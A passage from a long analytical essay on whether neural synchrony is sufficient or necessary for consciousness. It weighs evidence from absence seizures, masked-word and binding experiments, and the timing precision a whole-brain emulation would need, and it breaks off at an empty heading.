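Recordings from neurons in rats avoid most of this difficulty. Chipaux and colleagues sedated rats, which still had seizures, and recorded from the part of the somatosensory cortex where those seizures start. A puff of air on the whiskers changed the neurons' voltage after about 17.5 ms, both during and between seizures. Neurons that could fire in response did so with a probability of 0.37 during seizures and 0.43 between them, and the difference was not significant. When the puff did not trigger an action potential, the voltage change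 was larger during seizures (9.4 mV) than between them (5.2 mV), probably because the neurons' resting voltage was lower during seizures.

Synchrony therefore did not prevent these neurons from receiving a signal or responding to it. Chipaux and colleagues suggest that the discharge interrupts the activity that normally follows. On one view, a stimulus becomes conscious only if it leads to about 500 ms of further activity. At three cycles a second, the next EEG spike arrives within 333 ms, before that activity could finish. Earlier experiments support this idea, because electrically stimulating a person's somatosensory cortex less than 500 ms after a touch could stop them from feeling it.

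The girl described in the previous section remained normally aware during her discharges, so a rhythm near 3 Hz does not always interrupt perception. Her discharges may have been too weak to do so, or may not have reached the necessary areas. In either case, the rate of the rhythm alone does not explain why other children stop responding.

### The response does not spread normally

A response in a sensory area may have little effect elsewhere. In *EEG-fMRI in awake rat and whole-brain simulations show decreased brain responsiveness* (2024), Stenroos, Guillemain and colleagues trained rats to lie still in a scanner, then flashed light at them or puffed air on their whiskers for six seconds at a time. The flashes produced significant signal changes in 2.4 times as many places in the brain between seizures as during them, and the air puffs in 2.8 times as many. During seizures, the signal in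 the relevant sensory cortex fell instead of rising.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Chipaux and colleagues, because the methods measure different things. An EEG response shows a brief change after each stimulus, whereas fMRI shows the overall change in activity over several seconds. Stenroos and colleagues argue that a neuron can respond to each puff and still be less active overall if the seizure suppresses it more than the puff excites it. Seizures without a stimulus also lowered the signal in much of the cortex, so a lower signal during stimulation does not mean that the stimulus itself lowered it.

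They also simulated the rat brain as a network of connected regions. When they strengthened a current that makes neurons less excitable after they have been active, the simulated brain switched from irregular activity to spike-and-wave discharges. Stimulating the primary visual cortex then affected far fewer regions. But the stronger current both synchronised the regions and made the neurons harder to excite, so the simulation cannot show which change limited the spread.

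Sumsky, Ashmeade and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral unresponsiveness and impaired auditory event-related potentials in the anterior insula*, looked for a place in the brain where a signal is lost during seizures. They recorded from the primary auditory cortex and the anterior insula, a part of the association cortex that helps identify important events, while 10 rats did a version of McCafferty's task, licking a spout after a tone. As in the earlier experiment, the rats responded to most tones between seizures and to almost none during them.

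The auditory cortex responded about the same to tones during and between seizures. In rats without epilepsy, the insula produced a series of waves that lasted as long as the tone. These waves were weaker in the epileptic rats between seizures and lost their regular form during seizures. When rats had eaten enough and stopped responding to most tones, the waves became smaller but kept their form. The loss of form during seizures therefore does not seem to be caused just by a lack of interest in the reward.

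The result fits the idea that a tone reaches the auditory cortex but does not affect the areas that guide a response. Sumsky and colleagues recorded from only two areas and tested only one sense, so the insula may not be the only place where this happens. Wave size is also not a reliable measure of awareness, since the epileptic rats had weaker waves between seizures but still responded to most tones. And because the researchers averaged many trials, the waves could have continued during seizures but disappeared from the average because their timing varied from tone to tone.

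Massimini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied magnetic pulses to the brains of sleeping people. Therefore, in both sleep and absence seizures, a strong local response can occur without the normal effects elsewhere.

### A circuit that increases communication

Seizures may also strengthen communication along some routes. Hull and colleagues found that their simulated seizures depended on coupling between cortical regions and stopped only when that coupling became six times weaker. In recordings from mice, the regions had different dominant frequencies before a seizure and moved to a common frequency when it began. The neurons that followed the seizure frequency most closely at the start were in the deep motor cortex, the deep somatosensory cortex and the posterior thalamic nucleus, which sends signals to both.

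Hull and colleagues then used light to activate neurons in the motor cortex and the posterior thalamus. Stimulating either area alone had little immediate effect on firing in the somatosensory cortex. Activating the thalamus 15 ms before the motor cortex produced strong firing in the somatosensory cortex, but delays of 0 and 60 ms did not. This suggests that the thalamus can briefly make one part of the cortex more responsive to another. Stimulating both areas with a delay of 0 or 15 ms also started a short oscillation at the usual seizure frequency.

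This is evidence that coupling and precise timing help cause the seizure, but not the loss of awareness. The experiments with light did not test whether the mice remained aware, and Hull and colleagues link the circuit to unconsciousness partly because other research implicates it in anaesthesia. Strong communication between motor and somatosensory areas could prevent other signals from spreading, but nobody has tested this by tracking a sensory signal through the brain while changing the activity of the posterior thalamus.

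### Experiments that would separate the explanations

If excess synchrony takes awareness away, reducing it should restore awareness even when arousal and firing rates stay the same. The explanations make different predictions about such experiments:

| Experiment | Excess synchrony is the cause | Lost arousal is the cause | Blocked communication is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce synchrony during a seizure, with arousal and firing rates unchanged | Awareness returns | Awareness stays absent | Awareness returns only if signals spread again |
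| Restore arousal during a seizure, with synchrony unchanged | Awareness stays absent | Awareness returns | Awareness returns only if signals spread again |
| Impose the same synchrony on an alert animal, with arousal and firing rates unchanged | Awareness fades | Awareness continues | Awareness fades only if signals stop spreading |

Communication can fail because of excess synchrony, low arousal or something else, so failed communication can explain the loss of awareness together with either of the other explanations. Researchers would have to measure how signals spread in each experiment, not just whether the animal responds. They would also need better evidence of awareness than licking or pressing a button.

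These experiments are difficult because the variables affect one another. Acetylcholine arouses the cortex but also disrupts slow rhythms, and a loud sound can both get a patient's attention and end the seizure. Hull and colleagues came close to changing timing alone by sending the same pulses of light to two areas with different delays. But the delays also changed how much the somatosensory neurons fired, so a further experiment would have to correct for that.

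Clinical trials such as START, which Sumsky and colleagues cite, may help answer this question. START uses thalamic stimulation to try to restore arousal in people with temporal lobe epilepsy. If patients regained awareness while synchrony between distant areas stayed high, excess synchrony could not have been what kept them unaware. If synchrony fell at the same time, the result would be consistent with both explanations.

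Until we have such results, comparing seizures in the same patient is the best test in people. Researchers could measure synchrony, signs of arousal and responses to a flash in every seizure, then check which best predicts whether the patient can still pick out an X. Guo and colleagues had too few patients with both kinds of seizure to settle this, and they could not use the strength of their EEG signals to separate synchrony from the number of neurons involved.

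### A counterexample does not need a cause

The argument against sufficiency does not require synchrony to cause the loss of awareness. If neurons are synchronous and the person has no experience, that kind of synchrony is not sufficient for experience, even if failed arousal is the whole reason the experience is missing. In the same way, a car standing in neutral with its engine running shows that a running engine is not enough to make a car move, even though the engine is not what keeps the car still.

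A synchrony theorist could reply that synchrony is sufficient in a cortex that is properly aroused. Seizures that produce a sleep-like state would not refute this claim, but the claim makes arousal a second requirement. She would also have to explain tonic-clonic seizures, in which people lose consciousness although much of their cortex is highly active. She might answer that such activity is not normal arousal, but she would then need to define arousal without referring to consciousness.

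The cause of the loss of awareness matters more for other claims in the debate. Tononi's explanation of absence seizures requires synchrony, or whatever produces it, to reduce the number of states available to the brain. The proposal that consciousness has an upper limit on synchrony also requires excess synchrony to disrupt consciousness. If a patient could regain awareness while the same synchrony continued, that limit would be wrong, but the earlier period without awareness would still show that the synchrony was not sufficient.

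## Does selective synchrony save the theory?

Synchrony theorists can accept that some kinds of synchrony occur without experience and still hold that another kind produces it. Their best candidate is selective synchrony. A seizure that drives most of the cortex with one rhythm should disrupt it. It is less clear whether selective synchrony reliably accompanies awareness, and whether it explains anything that differentiation and integration don't.

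### The refined requirement

Selective synchrony makes four demands on a brain:

1. Some groups of neurons fire within a few milliseconds of one another, and which groups do so depends on what the person perceives.
2. Other active groups stay out of step with them.
3. The arrangement lasts a fraction of a second and then gives way to another.
4. The brain can form a great many such arrangements.

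In a waking person, the stimulus largely determines the arrangement of synchronised groups. A dreamer has vivid experiences without a matching stimulus, so the arrangement would have to follow the dream's content. Singer's version also requires the synchronised groups to lie in distant areas of the cortex.

Timing of this kind can distinguish many states, so the refined theory has a form of differentiation built into it. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight active groups of neurons into sets that fire together, which is about 12 bits of information if the brain uses them all equally often. Crick and Koch thought that only a few distinct oscillations could coexist. With at most three sets, the number falls to 1,094, or about 10 bits. If a discharge forces all eight groups into one set, only one arrangement remains and the grouping carries no information.

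| Demand | Alert waking | Absence seizure | Slow-wave sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping depends on content | Shown for visual neurons in cats | Not measured | Not measured |
| Other groups stay out of step | Yes | Less than usual, at the time scale of the discharge | Between distant regions, but much less within a region |
| Arrangement is brief | Yes | One rhythm lasts for seconds | Gamma bursts are brief, but the slow rhythm continues |
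| Many arrangements available | Probably | Probably fewer | Probably fewer |

Requiring selective synchrony gives the verdicts a synchrony theorist wants about seizures and deep sleep, but partly by inference. Most of the evidence about these states concerns slow rhythms, whereas the requirement concerns timing within gamma cycles. A brain could in principle have both slow rhythms and selective gamma synchrony. In a 3 Hz discharge, neurons that are active for a third of each cycle have time for four gamma cycles before they fall silent, and different groups of them could synchronize in each burst.

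For the theory to hold, selective synchrony must therefore disappear in children who lose awareness during a discharge and persist in the girl who had discharges for nine years with no disturbance of consciousness. Nobody has tested either prediction.

### A minimum and a maximum

Bartolomei and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Workspace (GW) Theory of Consciousness and Epilepsy*, proposed a simpler way to save the theory, in which consciousness would require synchrony between a minimum and a maximum. They start from the global workspace theory, in which too little coherence would leave distant regions of the cortex working separately. Drawing on recordings of temporal lobe seizures that Arthuis and colleagues published in 2009, they suggest that too much is also harmful, because the network would not be differentiated enough to represent anything.

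Requiring the amount of synchrony to fall within a range is weaker than requiring synchrony to be selective. Suppose eight groups of neurons split into two sets of four, and each group fires in step with the others in its set but not with those in the other set. Then 12 of the 28 pairs of groups are in step, or 43%. There are 35 ways to split the groups like this, and all of them give the same 43%. A brain that switched between the 35 arrangements as the scene changed would have the same average synchrony as a brain stuck in one of them. Both could fall within the range, but only the first would be selective.

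The range is easier to measure because researchers can calculate average synchrony without knowing what each neuron represents. But it is at best a condition that selective synchrony would normally meet.

### Is the repair ad hoc?

Critics call a repair ad hoc if it changes a theory only to escape a counterexample and predicts nothing new. Selectivity does not meet the first condition, because it was already part of Crick and Koch's proposal in 1990. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (2022) traces the idea back further, to von der Malsburg and to the psychologist Peter Milner, who proposed that cells separate their firing in time to signal which of them belong together. The emphasis on distant areas also predates the seizure objection, which Tononi and Koch published in 2008.

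The upper limit on synchrony is less independent of the seizure evidence. Bartolomei and Naccache proposed it to interpret seizure recordings, so its fit with those recordings cannot also count as a successful prediction.

Selective synchrony does make predictions unrelated to seizures. In *Rhythms of Consciousness*, Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009) propose that the contents of consciousness depend on which groups of neurons belong to a large gamma-synchronous ensemble at the time. They think these ensembles form and dissolve at the theta rhythm, 4 to 7 Hz, which would allow only one new experience per theta cycle. They cite the attentional blink, in which people tend to miss the second of two targets when it follows the first by about 180 to 500 ms. These delays correspond to rhythms of 5.5 to 2 Hz, and performance is usually worst at about 225 ms, or 4.4 Hz.

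The match is loose because much of that range is slower than theta. A workspace that can admit only one item at a time would also produce a blink, so the result does not favour synchrony in particular.

Their own experiment used binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and the person's perception switches between them. According to Noreika, gamma synchrony over frontal and parietal regions rose twice before people reported a switch, the second time 280 to 220 ms before the response. If people took about 250 ms to react, the second rise coincided with the new image becoming conscious.

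The theory's details are more open to the charge of being ad hoc. Singer allows that the extent, precision and stability of synchrony may matter, but a theorist who has not specified how much of each is required can answer any counterexample by raising one of those requirements. Noreika accepts that a more exact form of synchrony might always accompany consciousness, but in 2015 found no evidence for one.

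### Does synchrony do any work of its own?

Two brains could have equally large repertoires of states, and parts that influence one another equally strongly, even if one grouped its neurons by timing and the other by firing rate. Tononi would have no reason to think that only the first is conscious. If he is right, differentiation and integration explain consciousness, and synchrony is just one way to achieve them.

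The properties don't always occur together. The eight units wired as a Hamming code have high neural complexity although no pair is correlated. Conversely, two groups of neurons that always fire separately meet the requirement that some neurons stay out of step, but if the arrangement never changes, it adds nothing to the repertoire.

Some evidence favours the simpler explanation. *Neural correlates of consciousness* (2016), by Koch, Massimini and colleagues, concluded that measures of differentiation and integration were more promising indices of consciousness than some earlier candidates, which had "proved illusory". Noreika describes a study by Sitt and colleagues of 75 patients in a vegetative state and 68 in a minimally conscious state. The minimally conscious patients had more complex EEG signals over the parietal cortex and shared more information between electrodes at theta and alpha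 frequencies. No measure of gamma connectivity distinguished the groups. This counts against gamma synchrony as a sign that someone is conscious, although scalp electrodes detect gamma poorly and the study did not test whether synchrony varied with what patients perceived.

A synchrony theorist can reply that complexity scores do not measure what a person experiences. Noreika points out that the perturbational complexity index does not differ systematically between waking people whose eyes are open and those whose eyes are closed. Which neurons fire together could explain the difference between seeing a face and seeing a house, even if something else explains why the person is conscious at all. But the index's limitation may not apply to Tononi's theory, which holds that a network's activity and connections determine both the content and the degree of experience.

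In another reply, Singer notes that researchers have proposed synchrony and other timing relations as a source of the brain's complex dynamics. If they are right, abolishing selective synchrony would shrink the repertoire, so synchrony would have a real function in human brains. But a system that achieved the same repertoire in some other way could still be conscious, so accepting this reply means giving up the claim that consciousness requires synchrony in every possible system.

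### Seen and unseen words

Selective synchrony might also occur without awareness. Charles Gray, Singer and colleagues used anaesthetised cats in their 1989 experiment, in which one long bar produced more synchrony than two short ones. If those cats were unconscious, selective synchrony over a few millimetres is not sufficient for consciousness. The anaesthesia may have been too light to remove all experience, but a theorist who relies on this has very little evidence that the cats experienced anything.

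Singer's requirement that distant areas synchronise avoids this counterexample. In 2007 Melloni, Molina and colleagues, in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, tested it by comparing words that people saw with words that they did not. Fifteen people each did 320 trials:

1. A Spanish word appeared for 33 ms, between two patterns of geometric shapes that lasted 67 ms each. The brightness of these masks determined whether the word was visible.
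2. A second word appeared 533 ms after the first.
3. The participant pressed a button to indicate whether the two words were the same.

People answered correctly in 94.5% of trials when the first word was visible and in 52.2% when it was hidden, which is no better than guessing. The hidden words still affected the brain. In a separate experiment, 20 people classified a visible word as natural or man-made 15 ms faster if a hidden word from the same category came just before it.

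Melloni and colleagues recorded the EEG with 64 electrodes and measured phase locking, which is how consistent the phase difference between two electrodes is from trial to trial, for all 2,016 pairs. Between 80 and 130 ms after the word appeared, phase locking at 50 to 57 Hz was higher for visible words, with links between the back and front of the head and between hemispheres. The strength of the gamma rhythm at individual electrodes did not differ. Both kinds of word therefore seemed to produce similar local activity, but only the visible ones produced synchrony over long distances.

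Singer's theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain by a single source of activity reaching many electrodes. Such a source would produce signals with no delay between them, but the phase differences did not cluster around zero. It should also have affected neighbouring electrodes most, yet many of the links joined distant ones.

The statistical evidence is modest, however. The difference had a p-value of 0.044, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers chose the frequency band and time window using the same data they tested. The words could also have set off gamma waves at fixed times in several areas without the areas interacting. Melloni and colleagues found no difference in the average response to the words at that stage, but they calculated that average from signals below 20 Hz, so it could not show a difference at 50 to 57 Hz.

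They also did not compare one visible word with another. Their results link long-distance synchrony with seeing a word but do not show that different words synchronise different groups of neurons, so the results support only part of the refined requirement.

Other experiments also found increased synchrony, but at a different frequency. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (Gaillard et al., 2009) reports recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Unmasked words increased beta synchrony 300 to 500 ms after they appeared, while masked words produced no significant change. Beta power fell at the same time, so a stronger rhythm cannot explain the increase in synchrony. Phase synchrony did not increase in the high-gamma band.

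*To Perceive or Not Perceive* (2013) reports that gamma synchrony, mostly at 30 to 45 Hz, rose shortly before people recognised an object. A measure that ignores signals with no delay between them gave the same result. Synchrony between distant areas often accompanies conscious perception, but these experiments do not identify a single frequency and time at which it always occurs.

Noreika's main objection is that the synchrony Melloni and colleagues found lasted only about 100 ms, while people can remain aware of a word for longer. He adds that participants also saw the masks, which did not produce the same increase. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because Melloni's team subtracted the response to masks shown without a word, which would have removed much of any synchrony the masks caused.

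A theorist can answer the first point by saying that synchrony brings a word into consciousness and other activity keeps it there. Melloni and colleagues propose that early synchrony triggers later processes, including a frontal theta rhythm while people hold the word in memory. They leave open whether the correlate of awareness is the synchrony or whether awareness emerges from the whole sequence. But if synchrony is only the trigger, it cannot be identical with consciousness, contrary to what the summary in Closer to Truth suggests.

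### Faces and objects that stay in view

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on what happens while an image stays in view. Supporters of the two theories and neutral researchers, working together as the Cogitate consortium, agreed in advance on the predictions and the criteria for failure. The neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

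The study had 256 participants: 120 in fMRI scanners, 102 recorded with magnetoencephalography (MEG) and 34 patients with electrodes inside their brains. They watched clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked for a few target images. The researchers focused on images from categories that did not matter for the task, to avoid confusing seeing an image with preparing a response.

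For each theory, the team tested whether faces and objects synchronised different areas:

| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Areas predicted to synchronise | Early visual areas and areas that prefer faces or objects | Prefrontal cortex and areas that prefer faces or objects |
| Predicted duration | As long as the image is visible | Briefly, about 0.3–0.5 s after it appears |
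| Predicted rhythm | Gamma | Gamma or beta |
| Phase synchrony inside the brain | Less than 0.75 s, at 2–25 Hz | None in the predicted period |
| Phase synchrony with MEG | Early, at 2–25 Hz | Early, at 2–25 Hz |

Most of the synchrony they did find came from each area's regular response to the image. If two areas each respond at a fixed time after an image appears, their signals will be synchronised across trials even if neither affects the other.

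The planned test therefore supported neither theory. A further analysis removed the regular response to the image and checked whether the strength of two signals rose and fell together. It found brief gamma connections between prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond most strongly to faces or objects, as the workspace theory predicts. But two rhythms can grow stronger together without keeping a fixed phase relation, so this is not evidence of precise timing.

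Ferrante and colleagues point out that synchrony theory doesn't make the prediction that failed for integrated information theory. Their results therefore don't refute Singer, whose theory doesn't require early visual areas to stay synchronised with the particular areas tested. But the results make it difficult to claim that an experience lasts only as long as selective gamma synchrony does, because people saw a face for 1.5 seconds and the phase measure showed no sustained gamma synchrony. A brief burst of synchrony could still have brought the face into consciousness, but the phase measure didn't show a gamma burst either.

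The null result is not conclusive. Only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. For gamma synchrony with early visual areas, the patients' data were 1.15 to 4.9 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. A ratio of 1.15 is almost no evidence either way. Ferrante and colleagues also warn that noise makes phase hard to estimate from such recordings, and they had no recordings of single neurons. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the study's more important lesson is about measurements rather than theories.

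Melloni and colleagues compared seen with unseen words, while Ferrante and colleagues compared faces and objects, which participants always saw. Neither study tested whether the pattern of synchrony differs between stimuli only when people are aware of them. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests in monkeys and mice, but of the same two theories.

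### Binding without synchrony

Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist who worked with Engel and Singer on some of the early synchrony experiments, now rejects the idea that synchrony binds features. His *Solving the binding problem* (2023) argues that the brain links an object's features by raising the firing rates of the neurons that respond to them. When a person attends to a red square next to a green circle, the neurons for red and square fire faster than those for green and circle.

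On this account, signals first pass from lower to higher visual areas in about 100 ms. Feedback and sideways connections then spread faster firing through the neurons that represent the attended object. This takes time, and the brain can bind only one new combination of features at a time. Familiar combinations don't need this process because some neurons already respond to them.

Roelfsema's most direct evidence comes from monkeys that mentally traced a curve from a central point to its other end while ignoring a second curve. In the primary visual cortex, neurons responding to the traced curve fired faster, and the increase spread along the curve. Synchrony was no stronger between neurons responding to the same curve than between neurons responding to different ones. The correlations were only about 0.01 and extended over about 100 ms, which is too long for gamma oscillations. One monkey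 showed no synchrony.

In another experiment, researchers used light to silence the primary visual cortex of mice just after its first response. The mice could still detect a striped pattern on plain grey, but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background. Later activity therefore matters for separating figure from background, but silencing removes both the rate and the timing of action potentials, so the experiment does not show which of the two is responsible for binding.

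Mark Histed and John Maunsell separated timing from the number of action potentials more cleanly. They used light to make neurons in the visual cortex of mice fire either within a few milliseconds or over 100 ms. The mice detected both equally well when the total number of action potentials was the same. Pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference. This is good evidence that the brain can add up signals over 100 ms. But the experiment did not test the binding hypothesis, because the mice only had to detect that something had happened, not decide which features belonged together.

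Roelfsema also argues that gamma synchrony doesn't extend far enough. It falls to zero between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, but the neurons that respond to an animal's head and legs can be centimetres apart. Synchrony between the first two visual areas is weak, and the action potentials arrive about 3 ms late. That is 12% of a cycle at 40 Hz, but similar delays at later stages would add up. Some pictures, such as gratings, produce strong gamma rhythms, but Roelfsema knows of no evidence that people perceive these pictures in a special way.

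Singer had already defended timing in *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* (2021). He argues that coincident firing keeps the representations of several objects separate, is quicker to detect than a joint rise in firing rates, and does not depend on how much those rates fluctuate.

Keeping objects apart by timing matters only if the brain binds several new ones at once. Roelfsema cites experiments in which people with several curves to trace traced them one at a time. Precise timing is much faster than firing rate as a signal from a single neuron, but only slightly faster as a signal from a large group. A neuron that fires 40 times a second instead of 20 produces only one extra action potential in 50 ms. Across 100 such neurons, the total rises from about 100 to 200, and random variation that is independent between neurons would typically change those totals by only 10 to 14. A receiving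 area could therefore detect the difference quickly without precise timing.

Roelfsema's evidence is stronger than the evidence for binding by synchrony, at least in tasks where an animal has to attend to one object and ignore others. Synchrony between distant areas could still matter for awareness even if it does not bind features. But binding was the theory's original motivation, and if the brain does not need timing to work out which features belong together, theorists need another reason to expect selective synchrony in every conscious experience.

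### The versions that remain

One version of the theory claims that brief synchrony between distant areas is necessary for new information to become conscious. No result discussed here rules it out, and Melloni and colleagues' results support it, although researchers disagree about the frequency. A second version claims that selective synchrony is sufficient, but only in a cortex that is already aroused and capable of complex activity. This version is consistent with the evidence partly because the added conditions explain much of it. The most cautious version treats synchrony as one way the brain achieves differentiation and integration. It fits the evidence best, but it is no longer a distinct theory of what consciousness is.

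To decide between these versions, researchers would have to change the timing of action potentials without changing firing rates. They could train monkeys to report faint objects and record from single neurons in visual and frontal cortex. They would check whether different objects synchronise different groups of neurons, and whether this happens only when the monkeys report seeing them. They would then randomly shift the action potentials in one area by up to 10 ms, keeping the number in each 100 ms the same.

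If synchrony is necessary, the monkeys should stop reporting the objects even though the neurons still fire faster for them. On Roelfsema's account, the monkeys should still see the objects. If synchrony is only a means to differentiation, they should stop seeing the objects only when the cortex also stops giving varied, widespread responses. No current technique can shift the timing of action potentials this precisely across many neurons without other effects, so early versions of the experiment would have to stimulate small groups of neurons and correct for changes in firing rate.

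A separate test could show whether selective synchrony is sufficient. Noreika suggests studying binocular rivalry while an anaesthetic gradually takes effect. Researchers could track the pattern of synchrony for each image as people stop responding. If the patterns kept alternating between distant areas after awareness had gone, selective synchrony would not be sufficient. If they disappeared while people could still report what they saw, it would not be necessary.

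## What selective synchrony would demand of a brain emulation's timing

A programmer could easily shift the timing of action potentials in a computer model of a brain without changing anything else, on purpose or by mistake. If experience requires selective synchrony, such a mistake could leave the model without experience even though its neurons fired at the right average rates. The size of the timing error needed to do this depends mainly on the speed of the rhythm.

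### Whole-brain emulation so far

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's activity closely enough to reproduce its mind. Nobody has built one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that a simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably produce a made-up one.

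To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its connections, and recordings of its activity to work out how the neurons behave. They have complete maps for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, but the largest detailed maps of mouse and human brains cover about a cubic millimetre. No team has recorded every action potential from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

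In 2026 the Janelia research campus and Google released a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. Hobbyists soon connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. He concluded that most do not reproduce the full path from sensation to movement, and that "we have not uploaded flies".

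Mineault also explains why a map of connections does not determine the timing. The map shows how many synapses link two neurons, but not how strong the synapses are, how long a signal takes to cross them or what electrical properties each neuron has. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain in which every neuron had the same threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. Real neurons differ in all three, yet the model produced simple behaviours. An emulation could therefore behave correctly even if its fine timing was wrong.

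### How much jitter a gamma rhythm can tolerate

Timing jitter is the random displacement of action potentials from their correct times, measured by its standard deviation, σ. If σ is 3 ms and the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the action potentials occur within 3 ms of their correct times.

To calculate what jitter does to phase locking, picture each action potential as an arrow on a dial that makes one full turn per cycle of the rhythm. The length of the average arrow is the neuron's vector strength, the measure that Sere and colleagues used. At a frequency of f hertz, an error of ε seconds turns an arrow by 2πfε radians. Early and late errors are equally likely, so the average arrow keeps its direction but becomes shorter. For errors that follow a bell curve, the vector strength R becomes:

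R′ = R × exp(−(2πfσ)² / 2)

Frequency and jitter appear in the formula only as a product, so phase locking depends on the size of the timing error relative to the cycle. The table shows how much locking remains. The last column is for two neurons that jitter independently. Their errors combine, so the locking between them is multiplied by the square of the factor for one neuron.

| Jitter (σ) | One neuron, 3 Hz | One neuron, 20 Hz | One neuron, 40 Hz | One neuron, 90 Hz | Between two neurons, 40 Hz |
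|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | over 99% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 94% |
| 3 ms | over 99% | 93% | 75% | 24% | 57% |
| 5 ms | over 99% | 82% | 45% | 2% | 21% |
| 10 ms | 98% | 45% | 4% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

To keep 90% of the locking between two neurons, the timing jitter σ has to stay below about 5% of a cycle, which is 1.3 ms at 40 Hz, 0.6 ms at 90 Hz and 17 ms at 3 Hz. The 90% target is arbitrary, because no synchrony theorist has specified how much locking an experience needs. But jitter of 10 ms would destroy almost all locking at 40 Hz, so it would miss any reasonable target.

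The same 10 ms of jitter would hardly affect a seizure. In the mice that Sere and colleagues studied, even the neurons that followed the discharge most closely had a timing spread of about 23 ms. Because the squares of independent errors add, another 10 ms of jitter would increase this only to about 25 ms. An emulation with coarse timing could therefore reproduce a child's absence seizures accurately but lose the selective synchrony of her waking brain.

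An emulation can reproduce the discharge without simulating individual action potentials. Stenroos and colleagues simulated one by calculating the average activity of groups of neurons. Such a model cannot represent which neurons within a group fire together.

A recording that sums many neurons might not reveal the loss of selective synchrony. If 10,000 neurons follow a 40 Hz rhythm perfectly, adding 10 ms of jitter to each neuron's timing reduces their shared rhythm to about 425 times the contribution of one neuron. The random part of the summed signal is typically only about 100 times that contribution, so the 40 Hz rhythm would still stand out, even though any two of the neurons would have almost no consistent timing relation.

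The simulation's time step is unlikely to be the main source of error. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), which documents one of the hobby projects, describes a program that advances all 166,700 neurons in steps of 0.1 ms. Rounding to the nearest step would add an error of about 0.03 ms. But the program uses Shiu's uniform settings, so its delays are wrong no matter how short the step is.

Very coarse time steps would also create synchrony that the brain did not have. With steps of 10 ms, for example, neurons that should fire 8 ms apart would often fire in the same step.

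### Wrong delays

A signal that always arrives 3 ms late has no jitter and still follows the rhythm, but at the wrong point in the cycle. This delay is 12% of a cycle, or 43 degrees, at 40 Hz, but only about 3 degrees at 3 Hz.

A constant timing error can put a neuron in the wrong group. In the earlier example of binding by timing, the neurons for green and circle fired 12 ms after those for red and square. If the emulation delayed the red neurons by 12 ms, they would fire with the circle neurons, and the timing would represent a red circle that was not there.

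Timing must be more precise when more groups of neurons share the cycle. If two groups are evenly spaced in a 25 ms cycle, a timing error of more than 6.25 ms puts a neuron closer to the wrong group. With four groups, the limit is about 3.1 ms.

Errors of this size could easily arise if an emulation used one delay for every connection. Varela's group put the delay between neurons at about 4 to 6 ms for local synchrony and 8 to 10 ms over longer distances. With every delay set to 7 ms, local signals would arrive 1 to 3 ms late and distant ones 1 to 3 ms early. A local and a distant signal reaching the same neuron would then shift by 2 to 6 ms relative to each other.

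Measuring phase locking alone cannot reveal such errors, because it shows how consistent a timing relation is, not whether it is correct. If the constant errors varied from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of 5 ms, each pair of neurons would stay as closely locked as before, but the summed rhythm at 40 Hz would shrink to about 45% of its size, as it would with random jitter. To find the errors, a researcher would have to measure the delay between each pair as well as the strength of the locking.

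If every action potential occurs 3 ms late, nothing changes, because the relative timing of the neurons stays the same. Adding 3 ms to every connection is different. Neurons excite and inhibit one another in loops, so signals would take longer to go round, which could slow the rhythm itself.

Running the whole emulation slowly is harmless too, as long as everything slows down equally. On an ordinary processor, the fly program takes about 85 ms to calculate 20 ms of the fly's life. If two neurons fire 2 ms apart in simulated time, the program takes more than 8 ms of real time to calculate that interval, but the neurons still fire 2 ms apart in the simulation. The limits on jitter and delays therefore apply to simulated time.

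### Which action potentials would have to match

The jitter formula assumes the errors do not affect later activity. But in a running emulation, a late action potential changes the timing of other neurons' firing. Shared inhibition might resynchronize the group, or the error might spread.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, studied how errors spread in a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's state and resumed it twice, each time using different random numbers for events such as neurotransmitter release at a synapse. Within 20 ms, the difference in voltages between the two runs was more than half the difference between unrelated runs.

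They then removed the randomness and added a single action potential in one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny pulse of current that moved most action potentials by less than 0.05 ms eventually had a similar effect.

If real cortex behaves like this, no emulation could reproduce a brain's exact sequence of action potentials for long. A second copy of the same brain could not either, so it would be unreasonable to require this of an emulation. The emulation has to reproduce the brain's typical timing relations, including how much they vary.

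When Nolte and colleagues gave the same model circuit weak input from the thalamus, however, the timing of its action potentials was reliable to the millisecond from one trial to the next. A researcher could therefore compare an emulation with its original just after a stimulus, when both should respond consistently. This evidence comes from a model of a small circuit in a young rat, and a whole human brain may be more or less reliable.

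### How to avoid hypersynchrony

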